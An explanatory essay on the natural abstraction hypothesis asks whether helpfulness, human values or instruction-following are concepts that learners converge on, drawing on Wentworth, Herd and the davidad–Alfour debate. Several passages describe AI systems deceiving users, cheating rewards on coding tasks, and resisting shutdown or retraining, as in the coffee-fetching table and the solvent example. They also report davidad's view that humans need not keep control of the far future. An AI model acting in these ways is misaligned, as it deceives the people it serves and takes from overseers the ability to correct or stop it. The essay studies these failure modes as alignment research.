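# Are helpfulness and human values natural abstractions?

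## What a natural abstraction is, and what it would mean for helpfulness or values to be one

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different learners, human or artificial, will independently arrive at the same compact summaries of the world, and that most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), has developed the idea since about 2020.

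The natural abstraction hypothesis matters to alignment because developers can train a system to act on a concept only if the system has that concept, or something near it. If every capable learner forms the concept of a tree, developers don't have to build it in. It is far less clear whether every capable learner also forms the concepts "what this person is asking for", "what would help this person" or "what people value". In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) regard the truth of the hypothesis as a crucial factor in how hard alignment will be.

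### Information that reaches far away

An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary of a system that keeps the information relevant to far-away things and discards the rest. It is natural when the summary comes out about the same whichever far-away things one considers. Wentworth's standard example, from *Alignment By Default* (2020), is a tree. A tree contains a vast number of molecules, but almost nothing about their arrangement affects anything at a distance, because the jostling of the air between the tree and an observer drowns out the signal from any one cell or ridge of bark. A few facts can still be detected from far away, such as the tree's height, its location and roughly what kind of tree it is. Someone sheltering from the rain and someone pricing timber need overlapping facts about the tree, and neither needs to know the positions of its molecules.

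Irrelevant details can still have effects. A butterfly's wingbeat may change a hurricane's course, but a forecaster who knows about that wingbeat and not the billions of others can't use it to predict the course.

Wentworth gives cleaner cases from engineering and physics in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A gear contains a vast number of vibrating atoms, but one number, its angle of rotation, is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. An electrical engineer can use the rule V = IR for a resistor and ignore its internal details. In a box of perfectly elastic bouncing balls, each collision magnifies any uncertainty about where the balls are, until only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box are useful for prediction.

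A system can predict well without forming such summaries. Wentworth's counterexample is a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. It would predict everything the forest does, but no component of it would correspond to "tree", so somebody would still have to specify which collections of molecules count as trees. Real learners have far too little memory to work like this. Some neural networks have a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees, and Wentworth's explanation is that compact summaries let a small system predict a large world. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a city would predict every choice its inhabitants make, but we would still not know what in the simulation corresponds to their values.

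Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information that is relevant far away.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts of ordinary human thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of learners form and use approximately the same summaries.

The first two are empirical. Wentworth hopes to settle much of the third by proof, with experiments to show which theorems are worth proving.

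Chan and colleagues break convergence down further, and one easily overlooked requirement is that useful summaries come in more or less separate units. Two learners might both track a gear's speed and its temperature. But a learner could instead track a single quantity that multiplies some power of the speed by some power of the temperature, and there are infinitely many such mixtures, each shading into the next. If learners picked freely among them, no two would share a concept, even though all of them had learned about the same gear. It seems plausible that the useful summaries of a gear are separate enough to prevent this, but it is less clear for something like kindness, which shades into politeness and generosity.

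### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the current formal version. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. A latent variable L is a natural latent over two parts of the world, X1 and X2, if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation, which means that P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) P(X2 | L). The two parts are independent given L, so someone who knows L learns nothing more about X2 by looking at X1.

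The second is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out L. In the approximate version, either X1 or X2 alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about L, where ε is small.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example of a natural abstraction. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the same temperature reading, and given that temperature, the molecular details of two well-separated chunks are independent.

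A biased coin illustrates both mediation and redundancy. Suppose a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is tossed 1,000 times, and let X1 be the first 500 tosses and X2 the last 500. For someone who doesn't know the bias, 350 heads in X1 are a good reason to expect about 350 in X2. Once they know the bias, X1 no longer helps them predict X2, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also satisfies redundancy, because either half alone is enough to estimate it closely. The standard error of an estimate from n tosses is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 0.02. One observer might count 343 heads in X1 and estimate the bias at 0.686, while another might count 358 in X2 and estimate it at 0.716. Their estimates are close even though they saw none of the same tosses.

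The agreement has limited precision. Rounded to the nearest tenth, the bias comes out as 0.7 from either half about 98 times in 100, but neither half can determine the third decimal place. The agreement also depends on dividing the data into large pieces, since one toss reveals very little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell use a die as their example, and expect much tighter error bounds from treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate observations.

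Their main theorem concerns translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same world with latent variables of their own choosing. It assumes three things:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2.
- Each agent's latent accounts for all of the dependence between the two parts, which is the mediation condition again.

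Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's latent mediates between X1 and X2, so it determines whatever they have in common. If Alice's latent is natural, she can recover it from X1 alone and from X2 alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use X1 itself as his latent. Alice's guarantee has to cover that case, so X1 must determine her latent, and by the same reasoning so must X2. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the agents have the same concept.

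The result still holds approximately when mediation and redundancy are only approximate. The uncertainty left over in the translation is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell check this on a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so the bias must determine that side to within about 0.12 bits.

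These assumptions are demanding when one agent is a person and the other is an AI system that predicts much better than people do, although the two need to agree only about the two parts of the world in question. More fundamentally, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2 and the two parts are otherwise independent. The theorem also covers only how two agents' concepts relate once they have them, not what a learner will learn. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to appear in many kinds of mind, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the two parts and most systems have limited capacity, but they offer this as an intuition.

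Two years earlier, Chan and colleagues had found that several of the programme's central claims were unproven. No theorem implied that different systems would learn the same abstractions. The mathematics described all the shared information together, without dividing it into separate concepts, and no result showed that the summaries are small. They also objected that the definitions depend on how one describes the system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information, but their centre of mass and the distance between them do not, and physicists use both descriptions. They further objected that information theory doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. A well-encrypted message contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader without the key.

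The 2025 theorem resolves one of their complaints, that earlier results held only in the limit of infinite distance, and makes the choice of description an explicit assumption. The other gaps remain. The one about extraction probably matters most for AI, because knowing that Alice's concept is some function of Bob's doesn't help much if nobody can compute the function.

### Four things one might want from an AI system

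"Aligned", "helpful" and "obedient" mean different things, though people often use them almost interchangeably. To see the difference, suppose the manager of a paint factory asks an AI system for the cheapest coating that will withstand 300 °C. The manager is the system's principal, the person or body whose instructions it should follow.

Instruction-following means doing what the principal says, as the principal meant it. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth considers a person who asks an AI for a way to make an exotic material. The person also wants the AI not to cover the earth in solar panels to power the process, but would never think to mention it. The list of such exclusions is endless. A system that follows instructions in this sense respects them because the person meant them, and to do that it must already know a fair amount about what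 people want.

Being helpful means serving what a person wants, which can require going beyond their instructions or against them. If a manager asks for the cheapest coating but wants fewer customer complaints, and that coating flakes off within a year, a helpful system points this out and recommends a more expensive one.

Human values are what people care about for its own sake. Suppose a manager asks an AI system for help with a task involving several solvents, one of which will seep into a river that a village drinks from. The manager has not asked about the village and does not care about it. A system that acts on human values gives the villagers' health some weight, while a system that is merely helpful to the manager may not.

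Halfway through the job, the company decides to shut the system down and retrain it because its engineers distrust its judgement about solvents. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let its overseers correct or stop it, and to help them do so. A corrigible system complies even if its judgement was sound, whereas a system with excellent values but no corrigibility might resist for the villagers' sake. People use the term in different ways. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, explains corrigibility as willingness to accept correction. Wentworth adds that a corrigible system tries to help people get what they want without pushing them, which is closer to helpfulness.

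Values also differ from the things people value. The villagers, the river and the pain of a poisoned child are things people care about, and *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes such things as inputs to human values. A learner could have excellent concepts of all of them without knowing how people weigh clean water against cheap paint. So evidence that "person" or "pain" is a natural abstraction is not yet evidence that human values are.

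The formal definition gives some idea of what further evidence would look like. Suppose X1 is a large record of the choices people make in one society, and X2 is a similar record from another. If a learner could recover the same set of trade-offs from either record, and those trade-offs accounted for what the two sets of choices have in common, human values would be a natural latent over the two. If the records yielded different trade-offs, redundancy would fail, although each society might still have a natural latent of its own. The records might come from hospitals and repair shops for helpfulness, and from kitchens and army barracks for instruction-following. In each case the records would share much besides the concept being tested, including a language and the facts of human biology, so isolating that concept would require the missing theory of how shared information divides into concepts.

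### From a concept in the model to behaviour

Widely used AI assistants are language models that developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict a very large body of text, one word or part of a word at a time. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and can simulate many characters, or personas. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, typically by training it on sample dialogues and rewarding the answers that raters prefer. Users then interact with one persona, the Assistant. The raters' approval is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real target.

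A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a model encodes something. It is simple if, for example, a single weighted sum of the neurons' activity is higher when the thing is present than when it is absent.

*Alignment By Default* separates three questions: whether a network trained only to predict will have a simple representation of human values (availability), whether later training will use that representation (selection), and whether the result will last as systems grow (robustness). Wentworth's guess for the first was about 70%. Adding the question of whether different learners share the representation (convergence) after the first gives a four-step argument.

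Availability means that the model has a simple representation of the concept. Accurate prediction does not secure it, as the molecular simulation shows.

A model can have a simple representation that other models lack, in which case convergence fails. For example, suppose one network is pretrained on the letters of military officers and another on the letters of nurses. Each might represent "helpful" very simply, but only the first network's concept would include deference to rank. Developers who rewarded helpfulness in both networks would then reinforce different things, and perhaps neither would be what they intended. Researchers have measured how far real models converge, with mixed results.

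Selection means that training attaches the model's behaviour to the concept. Suppose every model represents both what the paint manager wants and what a rater will approve of. Post-training rewards the answers the rater approves of. These are usually also the answers the manager wants, so the behaviour could attach to either concept, but where the two differ, the data favour the rater's approval. Wentworth hoped that ratings might be accurate enough to lead the learner to the real concept, yet too noisy for it to gain anything by modelling the raters instead. *Alignment By Default* concedes that there may be no level of accuracy that meets both conditions.

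A concept is robust if it still matches the intended one under strong optimization. A system that ranks plans for the factory using its representation of the villagers' welfare might choose well among the ten plans a human engineer would draw up. But if it searches through ten million, the top-scoring plan may score highly only because it is unlike anything in the data from which the network learned that representation.

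## The view that human values are a natural abstraction

Wentworth made the best-known case for this view in *Alignment By Default*, where he considered whether AI systems might come to act on human values even if researchers made no special progress on alignment. He put the chance at about 10%. In 2026 David Dalrymple (known as davidad), a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, made the stronger claim that the best language models have already learned a natural abstraction of goodness.

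### Why values might have a compact summary

Wentworth starts from the molecular simulation, which contains people's values and the trees in a forest but doesn't represent either separately. Networks trained only to predict do represent trees separately, across a range of designs and datasets, so Wentworth doubts that the cause is a rare feature of the network.

Wentworth argues that human values could have a compact summary even if they are a jumble of drives that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. An obvious objection is that nothing so accidental should have one, but he replies that trees are just as accidental. Evolution left trees with messy internal machinery, and the concept "tree" still summarizes the properties of one tree that affect the rest of the forest.

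Wentworth treats values as a property of people rather than as objects, much as a branching pattern is a property of a tree. The concept "human" summarizes whatever about one person matters to people far away, and he expects this summary to divide into roughly separate parts, one of which is the person's values. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the theory doesn't yet explain how a summary divides into parts.

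A better argument came from a commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, who suggested that a concept can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because it then helps predict distant events. Wentworth agreed and gave a similar example without agents. If a single tree were all that remained of the earth, much of its DNA sequence would not help predict anything far away, but in a world with many genetically similar trees, the sequence they share helps predict a good deal. Similarly, billions of people have overlapping values, which affect what they build, sell and forbid all over the planet. Representing those values is therefore useful for a system that has to predict the human world, and much less useful for one that only designs fusion reactors.

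On this argument, values are natural only for learners that have to model people. Another commenter on Wentworth's work argued that most civilizations would come up with the concept of a sphere, but few would think of the exact shape of a human body unless they had dealings with humans. Wentworth's case suggests that values are like the shape of the human body in this respect, which may still make them natural enough for systems that learn from human text.

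Wentworth also has a rough test for whether a concept is natural, which asks if people can usually work out what someone means from a few examples, without a formal definition. He thought human values obviously passed. He was less sure about evolutionary fitness, which people tend to get wrong until they see the definition.

The reasoning behind the test appears in AXRP, where Wentworth asks how a baby learns the word "apple". There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and everything else. Finding the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, but a baby needs only one or two. Babies must therefore begin with strong expectations about which groupings words refer to. Wentworth explains this by saying that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. No other natural concept lies arbitrarily close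 to "tree", so even a vague indication is enough to identify the concept the speaker means.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that values are a natural abstraction. Two people with similar brains and upbringings may complete each other's examples correctly because of those similarities, regardless of how the world is structured. People can also feel they understand a concept that nothing satisfies. One commenter's example was a voting rule that meets all the requirements in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no such rule exists.

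Wentworth takes it as a sign that a word has no natural abstraction behind it when its users keep confusing one another because each has a slightly different concept. He doesn't count the old dispute over whether a whale is a fish as an example, since a whale is a borderline member of a group that everyone recognizes. "Justice" is a harder case. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* expected human ideas of justice to be harder than "tree" to recover from the world alone, because the commenter thought they depended on innate social instincts, which are complex and have a long, accidental history.

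### The chance that training uses the representation

Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. His largest doubt was about how properties of natural abstractions work. He was also unsure whether natural abstraction was the right way to think about the question, although networks form simple representations of many other complicated things.

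The second stage is to train the system on feedback about what people want. This depends on the feedback falling within what Wentworth calls a window, where it is good enough to indicate human values but too noisy to reveal how people produced it. Within the window, a system that already has a simple representation of values can easily use it to predict the feedback fairly well.

A learner tends to pick up a consistent bias in human ratings when the dataset is large, because random mistakes average out as data accumulates and the bias doesn't. Suppose that raters compare pairs of answers and choose the worse one at random in one comparison in ten. In another one in fifty, they choose the worse answer because it sounds more confident. Among 100 comparisons, about two show the bias towards confidence, and a learner can't distinguish them from the ten or so random mistakes. Among 10,000 comparisons,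 about 200 show it, and a learner that models the raters' preference for confident answers will predict their choices noticeably better.

A commenter raised the related problem that a good predictor will represent both human values and what various groups of people say about them. Ratings based on what people say may match the concept of what some group says better than the concept of the values themselves. Researchers have since tested whether models learn the general concept or something narrower in training.

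Wentworth estimated a 10–20% chance that training would use a simple representation of values if there was one. Multiplying this by the 70% chance of such a representation gives 7–14%, hence the overall figure of about 10%. He most expected failure through deception, in a broad sense that requires no intent to deceive. Developers would try many training objectives and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, so they would be selecting for the appearance of good behavior.

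He roughly halved the figure for the long term. The method is unlikely to stay reliable as systems grow, so the first aligned system would have to help devise a better method, and nobody could be sure that the system was aligned. An aligned system could design its successor without passing on a distorted goal, but one that had merely learned to look good would probably build a successor that was better at deceiving people.

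One reviewer restated the essay's main idea in terms of data. If values are simpler to describe using concepts a system has already learned than using raw observations, the system needs fewer labelled examples to learn them. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on the window. But the system still needs some labels, which come from fallible people.

### Values and the things people value

Wentworth says almost everyone who discussed the essay with him missed the distinction between values and the things people value. He is confident that the things people value, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident that values themselves are, because they vary across cultures far more than ideas of what counts as a tree. In a later comment on another writer's summary of the natural abstraction hypothesis, he explained that the 70% estimate covered both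 the hypothesis itself and the claim that the things people value are natural abstractions, and that he would now say at least 85%. He said he was more uncertain whether values themselves are natural abstractions.

This is hard to reconcile with the essay, which applies the 70% to a simple representation of human values and supports that figure with the comparison to branching patterns. Wentworth has since acknowledged that the essay explained the distinction poorly.

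The distinction also affects the overall estimate. Training can attach behaviour to human values only if the system represents the values themselves, not just the things people value. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 85% chance that the things people value are natural abstractions and, if they are, a 50% chance that human values are too. Multiplying these by Wentworth's 10–20% for the last step gives between 4% and 9%.

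Shared concepts of the things people value would still be useful. Wentworth points out in AXRP that people's preferences are about the objects in their picture of the world, and that people cared about one another long before anyone knew of quantum fields. An AI system without concepts that matched those objects would have no straightforward way to represent the preferences. He also thinks that people are bad at reporting what they like, and gives the example of people who say kale salad is their favourite food. A system that learned values from such reports would learn a good deal about how people want to appear.

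The phrase "human values" is ambiguous. Another reviewer of *Alignment By Default* distinguished the values an ideal philosopher would settle on after very long reflection from "human values" as people ordinarily use the phrase. The reviewer would not recognize the philosopher's version even after seeing ten examples. Any system that learns from enough text will pick up the ordinary version, whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, but ordinary usage is contradictory and full of displays of virtue. The reviewer wouldn't want to live with an AI that maximized "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase.

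Wentworth suspects that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, though perhaps only in a world populated mainly by human minds. If he is right, the same may be true of helpfulness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that even niceness and cooperation would carry over to a mind that reflects on itself differently from ours.

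### A natural abstraction of "Good"

In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), davidad debates Gabriel Alfour, who organizes efforts to slow AI progress. Davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, late 2025), frontier models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good.

Until about 2012, davidad believed that a mind with superhuman abilities in every domain would also be superhuman at morality. He gave this up after DeepMind's game-playing systems, such as AlphaZero, showed that a machine could excel at strategy without any moral sense. He now thinks that a system can be capable without being moral, but that the most efficient way to build a generally capable system is to have it learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent, which also improves its concept of goodness. In Vals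 and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), he adds that pretraining on human literature already gives a model a fairly good account of goodness, so post-training has an easy target. He puts the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he considers unacceptable.

His "Good" differs from human values as people currently hold them, and he thinks some of those values conflict with it. He expects independent minds to agree on compassion, the relief of suffering and the avoidance of coercion, but not on one person, one vote.

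Good also differs from helpfulness. davidad writes that it "subsumes Assistant Niceness, and in many places contradicts it", for instance when the user is wrong. He and Alfour use "assistant niceness" to mean the helpful, harmless and honest manner that developers train into chatbots. Good, as davidad understands it, concerns conduct among many agents with many principals, so it would presumably give both the paint factory's manager and the villagers downstream a claim on the system. It might also conflict with corrigibility, since davidad thinks it would be a mistake for recognizably human systems to keep control of the far future.

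He concedes that models don't robustly act on the concept and that in 2026 they still often deceive their users. He attributes this to reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which has rewarded cheating, and to hostile instructions from the companies that deploy the models. He compares the models to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. Such a student makes different mistakes from one who doesn't understand it, and improves faster with practice.

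Every model davidad describes learned from human writing, which he regards as crucial to their having the concept of goodness. Their agreement about goodness could therefore come from what human literature has in common. To show that goodness is like the sphere rather than the human body, he would need agreement from minds that learned from something else. He expects this agreement because of a speculative theory about minds in different universes that choose which other minds to simulate.

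Alfour believes that no human or machine has yet discovered a natural abstraction of good. He thinks human moral judgement works fairly well close to everyday experience and fails badly outside it. In his view, anyone who had found the concept should be able to say which constitutions are better, what an entity with power over everyone else ought to do, and how to handle abortion and embryo selection. When davidad tried to answer the last two questions, they soon disagreed. Alfour rejected davidad's judgements that abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight and that the point at which a fetus could survive on its own is a major threshold.

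Alfour also objects that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. As a possible example, a commenter on the debate said that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes gave the position dominant in the language of the question, such as Russia's position on Ukraine when asked in Russian. If a model's answers in two languages imply different values, neither set of answers is enough to recover a shared concept, and redundancy fails. Such contradictions are good evidence that models don't act on one stable idea of goodness, which davidad has already conceded. They are weaker evidence that models lack a representation of goodness, because a model that can simulate many characters may represent what is good and still answer as a character who doesn't care about it.

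### What would count as evidence

Much of davidad's evidence comes from talking to models. He thinks that people who have done this for more than 1,000 hours can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and that question-and-answer benchmarks can't measure its grasp of goodness at all. Alfour replies that long conversations change the person having them, and that users tend to draw out of a model whatever matches their own psychology. He would give more weight to impressions from someone who had tested models in many real moral situations and classified how they acted, or to agreement among experts both sides accept. davidad admits that his change of mind should look suspicious to anyone who worries about being misled by a machine.

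They also compare morality to computing integrals, and discuss what the world would look like if morality were a natural concept that people hadn't fully worked out. In that world, Alfour would expect a standard definition of morality, exact solutions to whole classes of moral problems, and a set of tools that reliably work. davidad answers that people found the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. He sees the rights to life and property, the rule of law and animal welfare as comparable early results. Alfour thinks these have too many qualifications to count as such results.

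Alfour's list of developments that would change his mind includes:

- reliable solutions to coordination problems, such as the failures of democratic voting
- knowledge of how to raise children so that they thrive
- widely accepted answers to a few lasting disputes, such as those over euthanasia and prisons
- a standard way of dividing morality into parts that clears up much of the present confusion

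Davidad predicts that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will have mostly cleared up by 2032, though the answers may not yet be common knowledge.

Neither standard would settle whether human values are a natural abstraction. Models could have a sound concept of goodness while parliaments kept failing for unrelated reasons. And if people in 2032 agree more about ethics after years of consulting the same few assistants, the assistants may have caused the agreement. Alfour anticipates this, and asks that any new consensus not come from mass delusion induced by language models.

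The comments below *Dialogue* include a smaller test. Alfour would accept that a model had grasped a natural abstraction of lying if it stopped lying after a user objected to a couple of its lies, rather than moving on to subtler ones. Current models seem to fail this test, since davidad says he still encounters subtle deceptions every day. He attributes them to reward signals controlled by a less intelligent system, and expects truthfulness to prevail once models can improve themselves without that constraint. If a model trained without such rewards still responded to correction with subtler lies, that would be evidence against his explanation.

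## The view that following instructions is a simpler concept than human values

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in neuroscience, argued in 2024 that developers should train the first very capable AI systems to follow instructions, and leave human values for later. He also expected developers to do this regardless of advice, because it keeps them in control of what they build. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd still held this view but thought the approach would be harder to get right than he had first thought.

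Developers who want a system to act on human values have to train those values into it, including whatever they imply for situations nobody has faced yet. An instruction-following system only has to identify the person it should follow and work out what they mean, because that person supplies the goals later, one request at a time. Herd doubts that anyone is close to knowing what an independent AI system should do in the far future, but the manager of a paint factory can say what the factory needs this week without knowing that.

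Mistakes should also be easier to correct in a system that follows instructions. A system with slightly wrong values has a reason to resist retraining, because retraining would stop it from acting on them. If an instruction-following system misunderstands a request, the principal can give another one. The principal can also ask what the system plans to do, tell it to be honest about its reasoning, or shut it down for repairs. Herd accepts that this fails if the system only pretends to follow instructions, and he assumes AI will improve slowly enough for people to keep checking.

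Herd has in mind something like a good employee. When the boss asks for more sales of one product, a good employee doesn't get them by taking customers from the firm's other products. An employee who is certain that the boss needs a holiday still asks before clearing the boss's calendar. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check".

Herd claims that instruction-following leaves less to learn and that people can fix errors afterwards, but only the first advantage is about how simple the concept is.

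### Description length and the number of examples

One way to define "simpler" precisely is by description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of a concept in some fixed language. Learning theory connects this length to the number of examples a learner needs.

Suppose a learner chooses among all the rules that someone could write in L bits. There are 2^L of them. The learner sees m independent examples, each with its correct answer, and picks a rule that fits every one. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction e of cases. A bad rule fits any one example with probability at most 1 − e, so it fits all m with probability at most (1 − e)^m. Scott Aaronson gives the next step in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011): the probability that at least one bad rule fits everything is at most the number of rules times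 that figure, or 2^L × (1 − e)^m. Since (1 − e)^m is smaller than exp(−em), this probability is below d when the number of examples is

m = (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e

Suppose that instruction-following takes 100 bits to describe and human values take 10,000. These lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To be 95% sure of an error rate below 1% (e = 0.01 and d = 0.05), a learner would need about 7,200 examples for instruction-following and about 693,000 for human values.

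Both figures assume that some rule fits the examples perfectly, which is unlikely when fallible raters supply the answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) gives a more general bound that covers this case. With probability 1 − d, a rule's true error exceeds its error on the examples by at most √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m). Keeping that excess below 0.01 takes about 360,000 examples for the 100-bit rule and about 35 million for the 10,000-bit rule. Each number is about fifty times the earlier figure for the same rule, and the longer rule still needs nearly a hundred times as many examples as the shorter one.

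These numbers are upper limits, and a learner may need far fewer examples. A neural network also doesn't work through a list of short rules. It can represent an enormous number of functions, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that generalization depends on which solutions the learner is biased toward in advance, rather than on how many it can represent. The argument for instruction-following therefore holds only if the concept is short in the terms that the network is biased toward.

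### Length given what a model already knows

A description of either instruction-following or human values would be enormous in terms of atoms but might take a few sentences in English. Developers post-train a model that has already learned a great deal from text, so the relevant length is how much information they must add to what the model knows.

That amount could be small for both concepts. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, any of which could become its goal. A string of 50 bits is enough to pick out any one of them. Suppose human values took all 50 bits and instruction-following took only 20. By the first formula, with the same error and confidence as before, learning values would take about 3,800 examples and learning instruction-following about 1,700. The difference shrinks from a factor of nearly a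 hundred to about two. The simplicity argument therefore depends heavily on what pretraining has already supplied, though Carlsmith warns against taking this picture of pointers and stored concepts too literally.

The calculation works only if the model has human values as a single concept that training can pick out. A model might instead have many scattered facts about what people praise, forbid and regret. Developers would then have to specify how to combine them, which could take many more bits. So the advantage of instruction-following depends partly on how easily training can pick out human values. If davidad is right that pretraining already gives models a fairly good account of goodness, instruction-following can't take many fewer bits to specify than human values.

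*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) estimates this kind of length for real models by looking for the shortest program that, given a model's weights, makes the model reach a certain score on a task. A program could contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. The paper tests instruction-following with IFEval, a benchmark of requests that software can check, such as writing at least a certain number of words.

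The 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 needed a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to go from its pretrained state to its best score of 68.5% on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Its best score on grade-school mathematics took a program of only about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference on either task. So the program for instruction-following was not especially short for the base model, though developers can eventually make the behavior very easy to reach through post-training.

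These figures are also upper limits, since a shorter program might exist. Olmo3's post-training included training data for IFEval, which may explain part of the improvement. A model can write the required number of words without understanding what a user really wants or accepting a correction, so a high IFEval score doesn't show that it follows instructions in Herd's sense.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) provides the closest comparison for values. It describes a method for compressing people's choices between pairs of answers into a short list of principles in plain English. A language model reads the list and tries to reproduce the original choices. If a few sentences let the model reproduce most of them, preferences can also be described briefly to a model that already understands the sentences. But the choices come from annotators comparing answers and include their biases, so a list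 that reproduced them perfectly might still leave out much of what people value. Nobody has measured instruction-following and human values on the same scale, so the claim that one has a much shorter description for a pretrained model is a guess.

### Understanding what someone meant

In 2024, Herd described a system that learns what people tend to mean by what they say, without having to learn what they want. A commenter on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* doubted that a system could learn the first without the second. The commenter argued that people want a system to do what they mean, and what they mean depends on their values, so perfect instruction-following might amount to sharing the principal's values.

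Herd agreed that interpreting instructions perfectly would require a perfect understanding of the principal's values, but argued that instruction-following tolerates imperfect understanding better. The principal can explain a request in as much detail as it needs, and the system can ask questions when it is unsure. The principal can also give a standing order to check carefully before doing anything they might hate.

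This reply is more convincing for small requests than for large ones. To buy a coating for a paint factory, a system needs to know something about the manager's budget and customers, but little about the manager's views on justice or old age. If the manager asks it to end poverty in the region, almost anything the manager values could affect what the request means. The system would also have far too many questions to ask, and the manager might not know the answers.

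Knowing what someone values still differs from having those values as a goal. An instruction-following system can treat its picture of the manager's values as a belief and revise it when the manager objects. A system that has adopted a mistaken version of those values as its goal may understand the objection and still prefer its own version. This difference is a good argument for Herd's second advantage, that people can correct errors. It is a weaker argument that an instruction-following system has less to learn, since both systems may need much the same knowledge.

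### Different rules that all look like following instructions

"Follow instructions" can also mean several things. Suppose someone asks an AI system to fetch a coffee. On an ordinary morning, each rule in the table leads the system to bring one. The rules lead to different actions if the person decides to shut the system down while it is fetching the coffee, or has been trying to give up coffee.

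| What the system tries to satisfy | The speaker decides to shut it down | The speaker is trying to give up coffee |
|---|---|---|
| The last instruction | Avoids receiving the order, because the coffee would never arrive | Brings the coffee |
| The next instruction | Listens, but stays on so that it can follow later instructions | Brings the coffee and waits |
| What the speaker meant | Shuts down, if the request carried an unspoken "stop if I ask you to" | Brings the coffee, perhaps after checking |
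| What the speaker would want after reflection | Shuts down only if it thinks the speaker would still want this after reflection | May refuse, or bring something else |

The first two rows come from Herd. Current training rewards a model for carrying out the latest instruction. A capable system that cared only about this would have a reason to prevent any change of plan, because a change would leave that instruction unfinished. An order to stop would work only if it reached the system. This problem undermines Herd's earlier hope that instruction-following would bring corrigibility.

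His first fix is to make the system care most about the next instruction. Every request would come with a standing order to put accepting and following future commands ahead of the current task. It might also need an order not to pressure the principal into giving commands. But a system that has been shut down can't follow the next command, so this fix gives it a reason to stay on.

Herd's second repair is a ranked list of priorities. The system's first priority is to shut down when told to, and perhaps also when the principal is missing or would probably want it to. Its second is to stay open to further instructions, and its third is to carry out the most recent instruction. Herd admits that this feels like a clumsy hack, but he thinks it might work because language models already handle several priorities fairly well. The list is still short enough to write in a paragraph. But someone has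 to decide how likely it must be that the principal would want a shutdown, and the result looks more like a set of procedures than a concept that many different learners would discover.

The last two rows differ over how far the system should look beyond the request. In the comments, one person imagined a system that responds to a request for coffee by reorganizing the speaker's life so that they sleep better and no longer want any. Herd's good employee would bring the coffee, but a system that served the speaker's considered wishes might not. Another commenter described a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit. This could mean that the smoker really wants to stop and the smoking is a mistake, or that they want to smoke and the attempts to quit are the mistake. Even complete knowledge of the smoker's behaviour may not determine which interpretation a system should act on.

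Choosing among four rules takes only two bits of description length, but ordinary examples don't show which rule the developers want. If the rules lead to different behaviour in one request out of 10,000, about half of all training sets of 7,200 random requests would contain no request that separates them. A system could therefore learn the wrong rule and still easily meet the 1% error target. Developers can add hard cases, but only those they have thought of.

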